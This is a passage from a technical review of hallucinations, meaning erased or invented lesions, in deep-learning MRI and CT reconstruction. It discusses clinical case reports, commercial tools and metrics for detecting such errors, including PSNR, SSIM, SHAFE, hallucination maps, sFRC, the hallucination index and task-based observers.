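| Unclear whether they analysed small lesions separately | 36 | 1 | 37 |

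Only 27 studies clearly analysed small lesions separately. Many of the others measured diagnostic performance in some form, which tests lesion detection indirectly. The most common numerical measure, signal relative to noise in a large region, can improve when a lesion disappears. The network that averages two pixels, for instance, would do well on it.

The radiologists illustrated the problem with an experimental, non-commercial program that sharpened brain images beyond the resolution of the scan. It made the boundary between grey and white matter clearer, but also added a false lesion, enlarged one small fluid-filled space and removed another beside it. They warned that the result could still have scored as an improvement on a noise measurement over a large region.

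They counted both invented and removed lesions as hallucinations, and concluded that these are probably rare at the accelerations recommended for clinical use, but poorly studied. They knew of no reported cases from commercial tools used with recommended protocols. In the examples they reproduced, large brain lesions disappeared from learned reconstructions mainly above 24-fold acceleration.

This judgement is reasonable, but the lack of reports is weak evidence because fewer than a third of the studies clearly looked at small lesions. The group also pointed out that a radiologist can check a suspicious structure against neighbouring slices and other types of image. This helps more with invented details than with erased ones, because a reader who sees nothing suspicious has no particular reason to check. However, an erased lesion may still be visible in another image type from the same examination,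 since each type has its own measurements.

Small studies provide little information about rare errors. For example, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared standard scans with scans made using Deep Resolve, a Siemens product, in 26 patients. Four neuroradiologists, who did not know which method had produced each image, rated 113 pairs of scans. The pairs covered ten parts of the body, including only five each of the inner ear canals and the area around the pituitary gland. Even if a study of 26 patients found no erased lesions, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of patients, at 95% confidence.

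Some changes are too slight for a radiologist to see. In patients with multiple sclerosis, automatic measurements of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, were 4% larger on average in accelerated scans than in standard ones, and those of the whole brain were 0.9% smaller. People with Alzheimer's disease lose about 3% of their brain volume a year, so a doctor who compared an old standard scan with a new accelerated one could misjudge a disease's progress.

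### Lesions that faded or disappeared

The same group of radiologists published several cases from commercial tools. In one, a standard FLAIR scan of the brain took 3 minutes 38 seconds and showed several small bright spots in the white matter. An accelerated scan took 45 seconds. It still showed the spots, but several were less conspicuous, and the radiologists thought a reader could miss them. This nearly fivefold acceleration is above the usual range, and the overall contrast of the image had also changed.

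Another case involved tiny brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body. They appeared on a standard scan, seemed to vanish on a later accelerated scan, and appeared again on a standard scan after that. The radiologists ruled out small differences in slice position as the cause. The final scan makes it unlikely that the tumours had gone, so this is better evidence that the accelerated image lost them than a single comparison would be. It does not show whether the network removed them or the faster scan failed to record them clearly.

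A third case was a false alarm. An accelerated scan of the lower spine showed uneven brightness that could have been mistaken for a tumour in the spinal canal, but a standard scan several days later looked normal. The radiologists suggested two explanations, both involving the settings of the faster scan, which can change how bright the fluid around the nerves appears. If either is right, the false signal was already in the measurements.

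Individual cases show that a loss is possible, but studies of many lesions are needed to get some idea of how common it is. *Accelerating FLAIR imaging via deep learning reconstruction* reports more reassuring results for bright spots in the white matter. Readers rated 97% of them as equivalent or nearly identical to their appearance on standard scans. SSIM values in the areas around the spots were similarly high with and without the learned reconstruction, although the images clearly looked different, so even a score for a small region can fail to reflect differences that readers see.

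### Small brain metastases at half the scan time

Lemaire, Raboutet and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence solution to accelerate the acquisition of MRI images*, tested the commercial program SubtleMR on 33 patients with brain metastases or meningiomas (tumours of the membranes around the brain). They halved the scan time by collecting images at lower resolution, then used the program to sharpen them. Radiologists and radiation oncologists looked for lesions in the sharpened images.

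The readers found 92% of the real lesions in radiology and 77% in radiotherapy (sensitivity), and they reported no false lesions (100% specificity). The lesions they missed were less than 4 mm across and took up less contrast agent than the ones they found.

The group that surveyed commercial tools reports that readers in this study missed five of 94 metastases, and gives the same sensitivity of 92%. But missing five of 94 would give a sensitivity of 95%, and no number of misses out of 94 gives a sensitivity that rounds to 92%, because missing seven gives 93% and missing eight gives 91%. Five misses would give 92% if the total were a little over 60, so the two figures may describe different sets of lesions. The original abstract includes the 92% but neither the 94 lesions nor the five misses, so it does not resolve the discrepancy.

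The lower figure, 77% from radiotherapy, would mean 22 missed lesions if the total was 94. The images came from the same patients, so the gap between 92% and 77% suggests that the result depended heavily on who was reading them and for what purpose.

The fast scan itself probably caused part of the loss. Its image grid had half as many points in each direction. The group that surveyed commercial tools criticised this choice, because lowering the resolution in one of the two directions loses fine detail without saving any time in MRI. Much of a 3 mm tumour's visibility depends on fine stripes, which this scan did not measure. A different protocol with the same program and scan time might have preserved some of the missed lesions.

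Two other studies tested learned sharpening but were not about such a loss of resolution. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers examined scans of 47 patients and detected metastases better with sharpening. _Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images_ looked at microbleeds, tiny deposits of old blood in the brain. Two of its three readers thought that sharpening showed the microbleeds better. The third saw no difference in the microbleeds but found more artefacts.

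Both studies compared two learned reconstructions, one that sharpens images and one that mainly removes noise. They are evidence that a network can make small lesions easier to see, but the comparison would not reveal a lesion that both networks had erased.

### New artefacts with Deep Resolve Boost

Iagaru and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not rare in MRI. They cite a study in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* in which Hakim and co-workers tested Deep Resolve Boost, part of the same Siemens product family, on accelerated scans. Image quality was at least as good as in standard scans in 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one type of scan within an examination). However, artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of accelerated sequences, and new artefacts appeared in 84.8%.

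If all these percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of the sequences had both a new artefact and unchanged or better quality. In that case, either most of the new artefacts were too minor to affect the overall rating, or the readers gave more weight to the noise reduction.

The percentages may not share a denominator, however. Out of 33 sequences, 9 would be 27.3% and 28 would be 84.8%, but no whole number out of 33 gives 95.7%. The figures for artefacts could therefore come from a smaller group, such as the sequences in which readers saw some change in artefacts. This is only weak evidence, because a larger total, such as 231, would fit all three percentages. The denominator matters because 28 affected sequences out of 33 would be a very different result from 28 out of several hundred.

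The new artefacts commonly affected the brainstem and the grey matter deep in the brain, and the accelerated images showed some regions less clearly, including the hippocampus and cerebellum. In two patients, false signals in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there, so a radiologist who used the whole examination could have avoided a wrong diagnosis in both patients. The quoted findings give more detail about location than severity, and they do not include a count of diagnoses that changed.

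"Artefact" is also a broader term than "hallucination". It includes streaks, ghosts and distortions that nobody would mistake for anatomy, and faster scanning can cause some of these with any reconstruction method. The 84.8% is therefore not a hallucination rate, although the artefacts in the two temporal-lobe cases were realistic enough to mislead.

### Separating the software from the faster scan

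Most clinical comparisons set a slow scan with conventional reconstruction against a fast scan reconstructed by a neural network. If a lesion looks fainter in the second image, either the faster scan or the network could be responsible.

*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* avoided this problem by reconstructing the same breast MRI measurements twice, once conventionally and once with Deep Resolve. Because the measurements were identical, any difference between the images must come from the software. The Deep Resolve images had less noise relative to the signal, and readers found structures easier to see, although the measured contrast hardly changed. A researcher could use the same design to look for erased lesions, with the conventional image as the control, as sparse regularisation was in Antun and colleagues' test with symbols.

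A conventional reconstruction of a very fast scan may be too noisy or streaked to show a faint lesion. If neither image shows the lesion, radiologists cannot tell from the comparison whether the scanner missed it or both methods obscured it. They then need a slower scan of the same patient to find out, as they did for the vanished metastases.

Radiologists can also disagree about how the software affects an image. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two neuroradiologists compared conventional scans of 25 patients' eye sockets with scans that were up to 75% faster and reconstructed by deep learning. Edges looked sharper in the deep learning images, and the radiologists' confidence in detecting lesions did not differ significantly between the methods. But the more experienced radiologist preferred the conventional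 images for showing the internal structure of tissue. Sharper outlines can make an image look better overall even when the faint texture inside them is harder to judge.

### Why a missed lesion can seldom be traced to the training images

To show that a lesion disappeared because it was unfamiliar, a researcher would need to know that the scanner recorded it and that the training images contained nothing similar. Vendors publish little about how their products work, and they have a competitive reason not to, so hospitals usually cannot search the training images for a similar lesion or retrain the network with the lesion included.

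Checking the measurements can also be difficult, because software built into a scanner often gives the hospital no access to the data the network received. Independent programs that work on finished images keep their input, so a radiologist can compare the image before and after processing. With either kind of software, the accelerated scan normally replaces the slower one, so there is no standard image to consult.

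Certification does not remove this difficulty. Most of these tools are intermediate-risk devices, class II in the United States or class IIa in the European Union. When a manufacturer builds a tool into its scanner, regulators usually amend the scanner's existing approval. The American College of Radiology sets image-quality requirements for outpatient MRI through its accreditation programme, but many countries have no clear rules on how good an image must be for a given purpose or how many artefacts are acceptable. Where such rules are missing, the radiologist may be responsible for judging the tool without the images needed to do so.

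Even with full access, asking for a single cause can be misleading. In CT, for example, cutting the radiation dose to a quarter roughly doubles the noise. Suppose that a lesion differs from its surroundings by 4 units, that such differences had a typical size of τ = 1 in the training images, and that the noise at full dose is σ = 1. As in the earlier two-pixel calculation, the best linear method multiplies the measured difference by τ²/(τ² + σ²).

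| Typical difference in training (τ) | Dose | Noise (σ) | Factor | Lesion's contrast in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Quarter | 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Full | 1 | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| 4 | Quarter | 2 | 0.80 | 3.2 |

At a quarter of the full dose, the lesion almost disappears if the network was trained on low-contrast images. The hospital could restore some of the lesion's contrast by returning to the full dose, and the vendor could restore more by training the network on more varied images. Because both the dose and the training set contributed to the loss, a radiologist who found the lesion on a full-dose scan would show only that the dose mattered.

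Collecting more patients helps with common lesions but much less with rare ones. An abnormality that affects one person in 10,000 would appear about once, on average, among 12,000 patients, roughly the total in the 93 studies of commercial MRI tools. Such abnormalities are also more likely than most to be missing from training sets, so their details most need testing, but ordinary clinical studies seldom include them.

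## Measuring errors when the true image is known

A researcher who simulates a fast scan from a complete one knows the true image and can compare the reconstruction with it pixel by pixel. The usual scores average the differences over the whole image, so an error in a small lesion barely affects them.

### A missing lesion at 44 decibels

Apart from SSIM, the most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) gives the standard definition:

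PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE)

Here L is the range of brightness in the true image and MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. Higher values are better, and each increase of 10 dB corresponds to a tenfold smaller MSE.

Suppose a network reconstructs a 320 by 320 image perfectly, except that it erases a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels. The image has a peak value of 1, and the lesion is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. Each of the lesion's 100 pixels has a squared error of 0.04, so the squared errors sum to 4. Averaging over all 102,400 pixels gives an MSE of 0.000039 and a PSNR of 44.1 dB. Within the lesion, the MSE is 0.04 and the PSNR is only 14.0 dB.

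A second network might keep the lesion but leave faint noise, typically about 0.01, in every pixel. Its PSNR would be 40 dB, so it would rank below the network that erased the lesion.

This problem grows as methods improve. *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) reports that PSNR, SSIM and similar scores level off early and do not detect the structure that remains in the errors of high-quality reconstructions.

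### Measuring the error in one region

The simplest repair is to add up the squared errors only over a chosen region Ω. If x̂ is the reconstruction, the region-restricted norm is

‖x̂ − x‖_Ω = √( Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² ), summed over the pixels i in Ω.

For the erased lesion, the squared errors sum to 4, and the square root is 2, however good the rest of the image is. Dividing the sum by the number of pixels in the lesion before taking the root gives 0.2, the lost contrast. Darestani and colleagues measured error this way in marked knee abnormalities.

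The PSNR depends on which region the evaluator chooses. If Ω is a square of 40 by 40 pixels around the lesion, the PSNR rises from 14.0 to 26.0 dB. A region drawn tightly around a known lesion also excludes errors elsewhere, such as false lesions or the distorted ellipse beside the bird and logo.

### Testing the scores on planted errors

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) planted false structures in reconstructions of 1,450 brain MRI slices to test how well existing scores detect local errors. They used a diffusion model to restore each slice from a simulated low-quality scan. During restoration, they pushed the model away from the right answer in one to three small patches, so that the result stayed realistic. Two experts who saw altered and ordinary reconstructions mixed together told them apart with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

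Each slice had two altered versions, one with false structures that contradicted the measurements and one with false structures that agreed with them. Kim and colleagues then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each score separated altered images from ordinary reconstructions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores worse than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

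| Score | Contradicts measurements | Agrees with measurements | Real network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

PSNR and SSIM did little better than guessing. Multi-scale SSIM, which repeats the comparison at several resolutions, detected most of the false structures that contradicted the measurements, but usually gave the altered image a better score when the false structure was consistent with them.

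SHAFE, Kim and colleagues' own score, passes both images through a pretrained image-recognition network, such as ResNet50 or DINOv3. It compares the network's responses patch by patch and gives the worst patches most of the weight. The test may favour SHAFE, because the procedure that created the consistent false structures also used a pretrained network and pushed its responses away from those for the true image. The last column gives a fairer comparison, using 300 outputs of ordinary restoration networks labelled by hand. There, SHAFE with ResNet50 did no better than PSNR, but the DINOv3 version kept its advantage.

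Hand labelling has a weakness too, because experts can disagree about which regions are false. When two experts marked false regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Hallucination maps

None of these scores distinguish errors in well-measured patterns from errors in the null space. Bhadra and colleagues devised hallucination maps to show the two kinds of error separately.

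Their method relies on the pseudo-inverse of the forward operator, written A⁺. It divides each measured pattern by its gain and leaves at zero every pattern that A does not record. A truncated version, A_P⁺, also leaves at zero the faint patterns in the generalised null space. The measured and null-space parts of an image x are then:

x_meas = A_P⁺Ax

x_null = x − A_P⁺Ax

The measurement-space map, x̂_meas − A_P⁺y, compares the measured part of the reconstruction with what can be recovered from the data alone, so it does not require the true image. The null-space map, x̂_null − x_null, requires the true image. Bhadra and colleagues set the null-space map to zero at every pixel where x̂_null is exactly zero.

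If an instrument measures only the sum of two pixels, A⁺ assigns half the sum to each pixel. The true image (5,1) then has a measured part of (3,3) and a null-space part of (2,−2). The maps for several cases without noise follow.

| Instrument measures | True image | Reconstruction | Measurement-space map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels | (5,1) | (3,3) | (−2,2) | (0,0) |
| Sum only | (3,3) | (5,1) | (0,0) | (2,−2) |
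| Sum only | (5,1) | (3,3) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Sum only | (5,1) | (3.01,2.99) | (0,0) | (−1.99,1.99) |

The measurement-space map shows where the network removed contrast that the instrument recorded, while the null-space map shows false contrast that the network added and the instrument could not have recorded.

The third reconstruction erases the contrast, but both maps are blank because of the rule about exact zeros. Bhadra and colleagues wanted an image computed without any prior to count as free of hallucinations, and the pseudo-inverse alone returns (3,3) for a sum of 6. Changing each pixel by 0.01 makes nearly the whole loss appear. In a real reconstruction, the null-space part is seldom exactly zero, so the map usually shows erased details as well as invented ones.

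The truncation threshold also affects which map shows an error. The instrument that records the sum and one hundredth of the difference has gains of about 1.41 and 0.014. If the threshold lies between these gains, a lost contrast appears in the null-space map. If it lies below both, the lost contrast falls in the measurement-space map, but computing A_P⁺y then multiplies the noise in the faint reading by about 71, so that map would mostly show noise.

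### A network trained on adults and tested on children

Bhadra and colleagues used the maps to compare a U-Net's results on familiar and unfamiliar types of brain image. They trained it on 2,500 images of adult brains from fastMRI, then tested it on 69 other adult images and 69 images from a study of children's epilepsy surgery. They simulated threefold accelerated scans, adding noise to the measurements and a phase disturbance that the reconstruction methods did not account for. They also compared the U-Net with total-variation minimisation and a deep image prior, an untrained network like ConvDecoder.

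They then reduced each null-space map to a few suspicious regions. After evening out the contrast and blurring the map, they kept the top 5% of values and dropped any region smaller than 100 pixels, which is the size of the lesion in the PSNR example. Finally, they calculated SSIM within the regions that remained. The median scores were:

| Method | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
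| Total-variation minimisation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net performed clearly better than the other two methods on adults' images, but not on children's. The other two methods did slightly better on children's images than on adults', so the children's images were probably not harder to reconstruct in general. In one example, the U-Net added distinct false structures that neither of the other methods produced.

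The children's anatomy could have made the U-Net's prior unsuitable, but so could other differences. Their scans came from different scanners, and some of the children had presumably had brain tissue removed. The regions also differ between methods because each method has its own map.

The maps did distinguish one error from those caused by the prior. In an adult image, all three methods showed the same false structure, which appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. Bhadra and colleagues traced it to the phase disturbance. Comparing the reconstructions with the true image would not have been enough to make this distinction.

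### Comparing patches by spatial frequency

Hallucination maps require the forward operator, which a developer working from finished images may not have, and for large images the pseudo-inverse is expensive to compute. These were two of the reasons for an alternative that Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. It needs only the reconstruction and a reference image from a full scan:

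1. Divide both images into matching square patches.
2. Compute the Fourier coefficients of each patch and group them into rings, from broad stripes to fine ones.
3. For each ring, calculate the correlation between the coefficients F of the reconstruction and the coefficients G of the reference: Σ F G* / √(Σ|F|² Σ|G|²), where G* is the complex conjugate of G.
4. Find the stripe fineness at which the correlation drops to a chosen level, such as 0.5.
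5. Flag the patch if the drop comes at or before a second limit, the hallucination threshold.

A flagged patch is therefore one that stops matching the reference at too coarse a level of detail. Checking patches separately prevents the rest of the image from hiding a local error. Kc and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels for CT, because patches 96 pixels wide or more missed small errors and patches 32 pixels wide or less gave too many false alarms.

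The correlation does not depend on overall strength, so a patch that showed a lesion on an empty background at a tenth of its true contrast would still correlate perfectly. The correlation can also stay high when the network erases a lesion but keeps the textured tissue around it. If the lesion and tissue have unrelated patterns, and the lesion has r times as much energy in a ring as the tissue, the correlation is 1/√(1 + r). This falls below 0.5 only when r is greater than 3, so a faint lesion in strongly textured tissue can disappear without being flagged.

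#### Setting the thresholds

In the first CT experiment, Kc and colleagues consulted a medical officer and marked false plaques, indentations and distorted structures in five reconstructed images. They calculated the spatial frequency at which the correlation dropped in each marked patch and set the threshold just above the highest of these frequencies. This gave 0.35 stripes per millimetre, which they lowered to 0.33 because the method still detected all three kinds of error at that value.

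Under this rule, the threshold depends on a single marked patch, the one whose correlation lasts longest, which is probably one of the mildest. Kim and colleagues' two experts agreed poorly, so another expert might well have produced a different threshold. The five images also came from the same patient as the test images.

For MRI, Kc and colleagues chose the settings using theory instead of experts. They computed Bhadra and colleagues' hallucination maps for one child's scan and searched for the settings that best reproduced the regions in them. They arrived at patches of 48 by 48 pixels, a correlation level of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.16 stripes per pixel.

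Another option is to start the threshold at the finest detail that the measurements should support and raise it gradually. In a third experiment, an unrolled network called PAIL reconstructed a CT image from 36 views. With a threshold of 0.33, the method flagged nothing. With a threshold of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and the medical officer confirmed errors there, including altered bowel and a missing boundary between muscles. The smaller patches may account for some of the difference.

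#### Flagged patches in CT and MRI

In the main CT experiment, Kc and colleagues tested two networks that enlarge images fourfold, SRGAN and SR-WGAN. They trained both against a discriminator, using six patients' scans, reconstructed with a smooth filter. They then tested the networks on 188 images of a seventh patient, each in a smooth and a sharp version. As a control, they enlarged the same images by bicubic interpolation, a formula that needs no training.

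| Method | Flagged, smooth (familiar) | Flagged, sharp (unfamiliar) | PSNR, smooth | PSNR, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 3.7% | 6.5% | 36.7 dB | 33.7 dB |
| SR-WGAN | 4.2% | 7.5% | 39.9 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% | 33.9 dB | 32.9 dB |

Both networks had about 75–80% more flagged patches on the sharp images. The rate for interpolation rose by only about 6%, which suggests that the difficulty of enlarging sharp images does not fully explain the networks' increase. However, the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones only in the filter and showed the same organs from the same scan, so the result does not show how the networks would handle a lesion that no training image contained.

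SR-WGAN had a higher PSNR than SRGAN but also more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues could not say whether SR-WGAN made more errors or only caused more false alarms.

A flagged patch is not necessarily a hallucination in the usual sense. Interpolation smooths between pixels and does not add organs or vessels, but over a third of its patches were flagged because fine detail was missing. Kc and colleagues use "hallucination" for removed structures as well as added ones, and their method does not distinguish between them.

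For this task, the position of the drop helps separate recorded from unrecorded detail. Shrinking an image fourfold preserves stripe frequencies up to roughly a quarter of the highest that the original grid can show, and the threshold of 0.33 per millimetre lies at about 32% of that maximum. When Kc and colleagues lowered the threshold towards a quarter, the number of flags fell almost to zero, so SRGAN's errors were mostly in detail that the small image had not recorded. (The boundary is not exact, since shrinking without blurring first mixes some fine detail into the coarse.) The same reasoning fails for an MRI scan that skips parallel lines of coefficients, because a ring then contains both measured and skipped coefficients.

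The MRI experiment tested Bhadra and colleagues' U-Net, which was trained on adult scans, on 196 patches from four children's scans. With complete data and no learned method, 1% of patches were flagged. Setting the skipped coefficients to zero raised this to 11% at twofold acceleration and 31% at threefold. At threefold acceleration, 43 patches (22%) were flagged for the U-Net and 42 (21%) for total-variation minimisation, which needs no training. Kc and colleagues did not test adult scans, so the U-Net's 22% cannot be compared with its rate on the kind of scans it was trained on. Because total-variation minimisation did about as badly, most of these errors may have come from the missing coefficients.

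The medical officer reviewed the flagged MRI patches and found real anomalies in nearly all of them. This is good evidence that false alarms are infrequent, but nobody has systematically counted the errors that the method misses. In one example, both sFRC and the hallucination maps missed altered grooves and thickened grey matter.

### The hallucination index

A diffusion model can return a different image on each run, so a comparison of one output with the true image is incomplete. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, compare whole distributions instead. They simulate many noisy measurements of one true image, reconstruct each, and call the distribution of the results p. The reference distribution q is the true image plus random noise of the same strength as the noise remaining in the reconstructions. Nothing learned has touched q, so by definition it contains no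 hallucinations. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two:

H = √( 1 − ∫ √(p q) )

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Tivnan and colleagues treat both distributions as Gaussian to make the calculation practical.

They tested the index on electron-microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 simulated measurements per image. Less noise in the measurements reduced both the mean squared error and the index. Running more of the diffusion model's denoising steps reduced the squared error but increased the index, so they concluded that stronger denoising causes more hallucination.

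Part of that trade-off is built into the index. For a single pixel where p and q have the same spread σ and averages that differ by Δ, the index is √(1 − exp(−Δ²/8σ²)). An average error of 1 gives an index of 34% if the remaining noise σ is 1, but 93% if σ is 0.25. Denoising reduces σ, so the index can rise while the average error stays the same. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a method claimed to produce noiseless images always scores 100%.

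They also criticise null-space maps because noise can cause a network to add false structures even when the camera has no null space. They are right about the null-space map, but Bhadra and colleagues' measurement-space map does include such errors, mixed with whatever noise the network removed.

The index does not show where in an image the errors are. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) describes it as well suited to detecting false lesions, because a few unusually bright points change the tails of a distribution, but recommends calculating it over small patches. Kc and colleagues found that Hellinger distances calculated over whole images could mislead. For the four children's scans, the average distance was 0.230 for the U-Net at threefold acceleration and 0.264 for the complete data, so the accelerated reconstruction would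 rank as the better one.

### Asking whether an observer can still find a signal

Task-based measures test how well an observer can perform a practical task with the reconstructions, rather than how similar two images are. Researchers add a known signal, such as a small bright spot, to half of a set of images and simulate the scans. An observer, either a person or a computer program, then decides which reconstructions contain the signal. The score is usually the AUC or the percentage of correct choices. Unlike the test with inserted symbols, which gives a judgement about one picture, this gives a detection rate over many images.

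Several studies have found that a network can improve the usual image-quality scores without making the images more useful for their intended task. In *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, a U-Net at fourfold acceleration reached an SSIM of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for a conventional reconstruction, and a root mean squared error of 0.023, compared with 0.108. It did not improve detection to a similar degree, and in the example images the lesion disappeared at fourfold acceleration and above.

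The effect depends on the size of the signal. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, 2026) trained a program to make fine distinctions that test an image's resolution. At 4.9-fold acceleration, a U-Net had better PSNR and SSIM than the conventional method, but the program's AUC was lower on the U-Net images than on full scans, by about 25% for 4 mm signals and about 5% for 5 mm signals. The U-Net was still slightly better than the conventional method for these small signals at the same acceleration.

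People show a similar pattern. In *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks* (2022), four observers chose which of two U-Net images contained a signal, and their accuracy dropped sharply between twofold and threefold undersampling. The mismatch also occurs without neural networks. *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) describes earlier work in which classical regularisation greatly improved SSIM and pixel error but raised a program's AUC only a little.

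A computer observer can also work on the raw measurements. If it finds the signal in the measurements but not in the image, the reconstruction lost the signal; if it finds the signal in neither, the scanner probably never recorded it. For example, an observer that sees low-noise readings of both pixels can tell (3,3) from (5,1) almost every time, but it can only guess from the averaging network's output.

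*Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds* used this comparison for CT with 32 to 256 views. Having fewer views worsened detection from the raw measurements and increased the further loss from reconstruction, so both causes affected the same scans. A U-Net again improved on filtered back projection in the traditional scores but not in detection.

Processing cannot add information about the signal, so a network could not help an observer that already made perfect use of the conventional image. It can still help a person or an imperfect program if it removes streaks that had confused them. This may explain the small benefit Yu found.

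The AUC does not distinguish erased signals from invented ones. A network that erases one signal in five and makes no other mistakes has an AUC of 0.9, as does a network whose only mistake is adding the signal to one empty image in five. Counting the two kinds of mistake separately solves this. It is harder to deal with the fact that the result applies only to the chosen signal, because a network may erase or invent something that nobody thought to test.

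### Choosing a measure

None of these error measures alone can show that an error occurred because the training data lacked that kind of image. That requires a further experiment, such as retraining the network with the missing kind of image and reconstructing the same measurements again. Before that experiment, some of the error measures can show whether the measurements contained the detail.

| Measure | What it needs | Erased or invented details | Can it separate unfamiliarity from missing measurements? |
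|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR or SSIM over the whole image | True image | Both in principle, but small ones barely affect the score | No |
| Region-restricted norm | True image and a chosen region | Both, inside the region only | No |
| SHAFE | True image and a pretrained recognition network | Both | No |
| Hallucination maps | Forward operator, measurements and, for the null-space map, the true image | Both, except where the null-space part of the output is exactly zero | Partly: they separate errors in recorded patterns from errors in unrecorded ones |
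| sFRC | Full-scan reference image and tuned thresholds | Both, without telling them apart | Partly, if the scan omitted only the finest detail |
| Hallucination index | True image, repeated simulated scans and a noise-matched reference | Both, without a location | No |
| Task-based measures | Many images with and without a known signal, and an observer | Both, for that signal only | Partly, if the observer also works on the raw measurements |

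## Detecting errors when the true image is unknown

A hospital that runs only the fast scan never learns what the true image was. But it has the measurements, a forward operator, other patients' images and sometimes the network itself, which it can run again on slightly altered inputs. Researchers have used each of these to check reconstructions for errors.

### Comparing the reconstruction with the measurements

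The cheapest check is the residual,

r = y − Ax̂

where x̂ is the reconstruction. If x̂ is right except that it lacks a detail d, then r = Ad + e. For a detail in the null space, Ad is zero and only the noise remains.

Even a detail that the scan recorded can go unnoticed if a computer checks only the total size of the residual. Suppose a scan has 16,384 readings, each with noise of typical size 0.1. The squares of the noise alone add up to about 164, and the sum typically varies by 1.8 by chance. A lost lesion with ‖Ad‖ = 1 adds only about 1. Searching the residual r for the lesion's pattern, Ad, works much better. The computer multiplies r by Ad reading by reading and adds up the products, which gives about 1 with noise of 0.1. However, this requires knowing the lesion's shape and position in advance.

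The check also needs a noise level, which nobody had recorded for the brain scans that Iagaru and colleagues used. In one experiment they rejected reconstructions whose signal-to-noise ratio against the measurements fell below 26, but someone has to choose that cutoff. Metal or movement can produce a large residual, because A then no longer describes the scan. A network that copies the measured coefficients into its output, as Deep MRI does, has a residual of zero no matter how wrong the rest of the image is.

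Another simple check is to reconstruct the same measurements with a classical method and compare the two images. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) tested this on false details that the researchers had induced by slightly changing the measurements. Standard scores such as PSNR and SSIM between the two reconstructions barely distinguished the affected images from ordinary ones, although the researchers had not designed the changes to evade the comparison. Whole-image scores are insensitive to small errors even when one of the images is the truth, and the usual differences between the two methods presumably made these errors even harder to detect.

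### Searching for two images that fit the same measurements

If the residual is small, a user may still want to know how different the true image could be. Iagaru and colleagues propose two methods for this. The first needs no reconstruction at all, only a new measurement y, a noise limit ε and a large collection of images:

1. Simulate the measurements of every image in the collection.
2. Keep the images whose simulated measurements lie within ε of y. These form an approximate feasible set.
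3. Calculate the distance between every two images in this set, and show the user the pair that is furthest apart.

Any method's error must be at least half the distance between the two images on one of them. The user then judges whether a single realistic reconstruction could match both, which is impossible if only one contains a lesion.

The largest distance never shrinks as the collection grows. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it approaches the true diameter, provided that random sampling has some chance of producing every kind of possible image. For rare abnormalities, getting close to the true diameter could take an enormous collection. The search can therefore prove that a measurement is ambiguous, but finding only a small distance doesn't rule out ambiguity.

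On fastMRI the search failed earlier, at step 2. Since the noise level was unknown, Iagaru and colleagues looked for the smallest ε at which two of the brain slices would share a measurement, then asked whether a difference of that size could be noise. They compared the images by eye and ran a U-Net on both sets of measurements. If each reconstruction showed details of its own slice that the other slice lacked, the difference reflected anatomy, not noise. Even the closest pairs differed in this way. At eightfold acceleration, a slice of 320 by 320 pixels still has roughly 12,800 measured coefficients, and slices from two people's brains would have to match on all of them.

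The search did work on satellite images once Iagaru and colleagues cut them into small patches. The collection held only 179 pairs of images, each with a fine version (2.5 metres per pixel) and a coarse one (10 metres per pixel), but these yielded more than 100,000 patches. A fine patch has 16 by 16 pixels in four colour bands, or 1,024 values, and its coarse version has 64. With so few values to match, many patches had partners. The result is a pair of mosaics in which each tile shows one of two possible fine versions of that spot. One tile shows farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but fits the coarse image.

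Cutting an image into patches is valid here because each coarse pixel depends only on nearby fine pixels. The same method can't be used in MRI, where every Fourier coefficient depends on every pixel.

### Pasting in a detail that the scan could have missed

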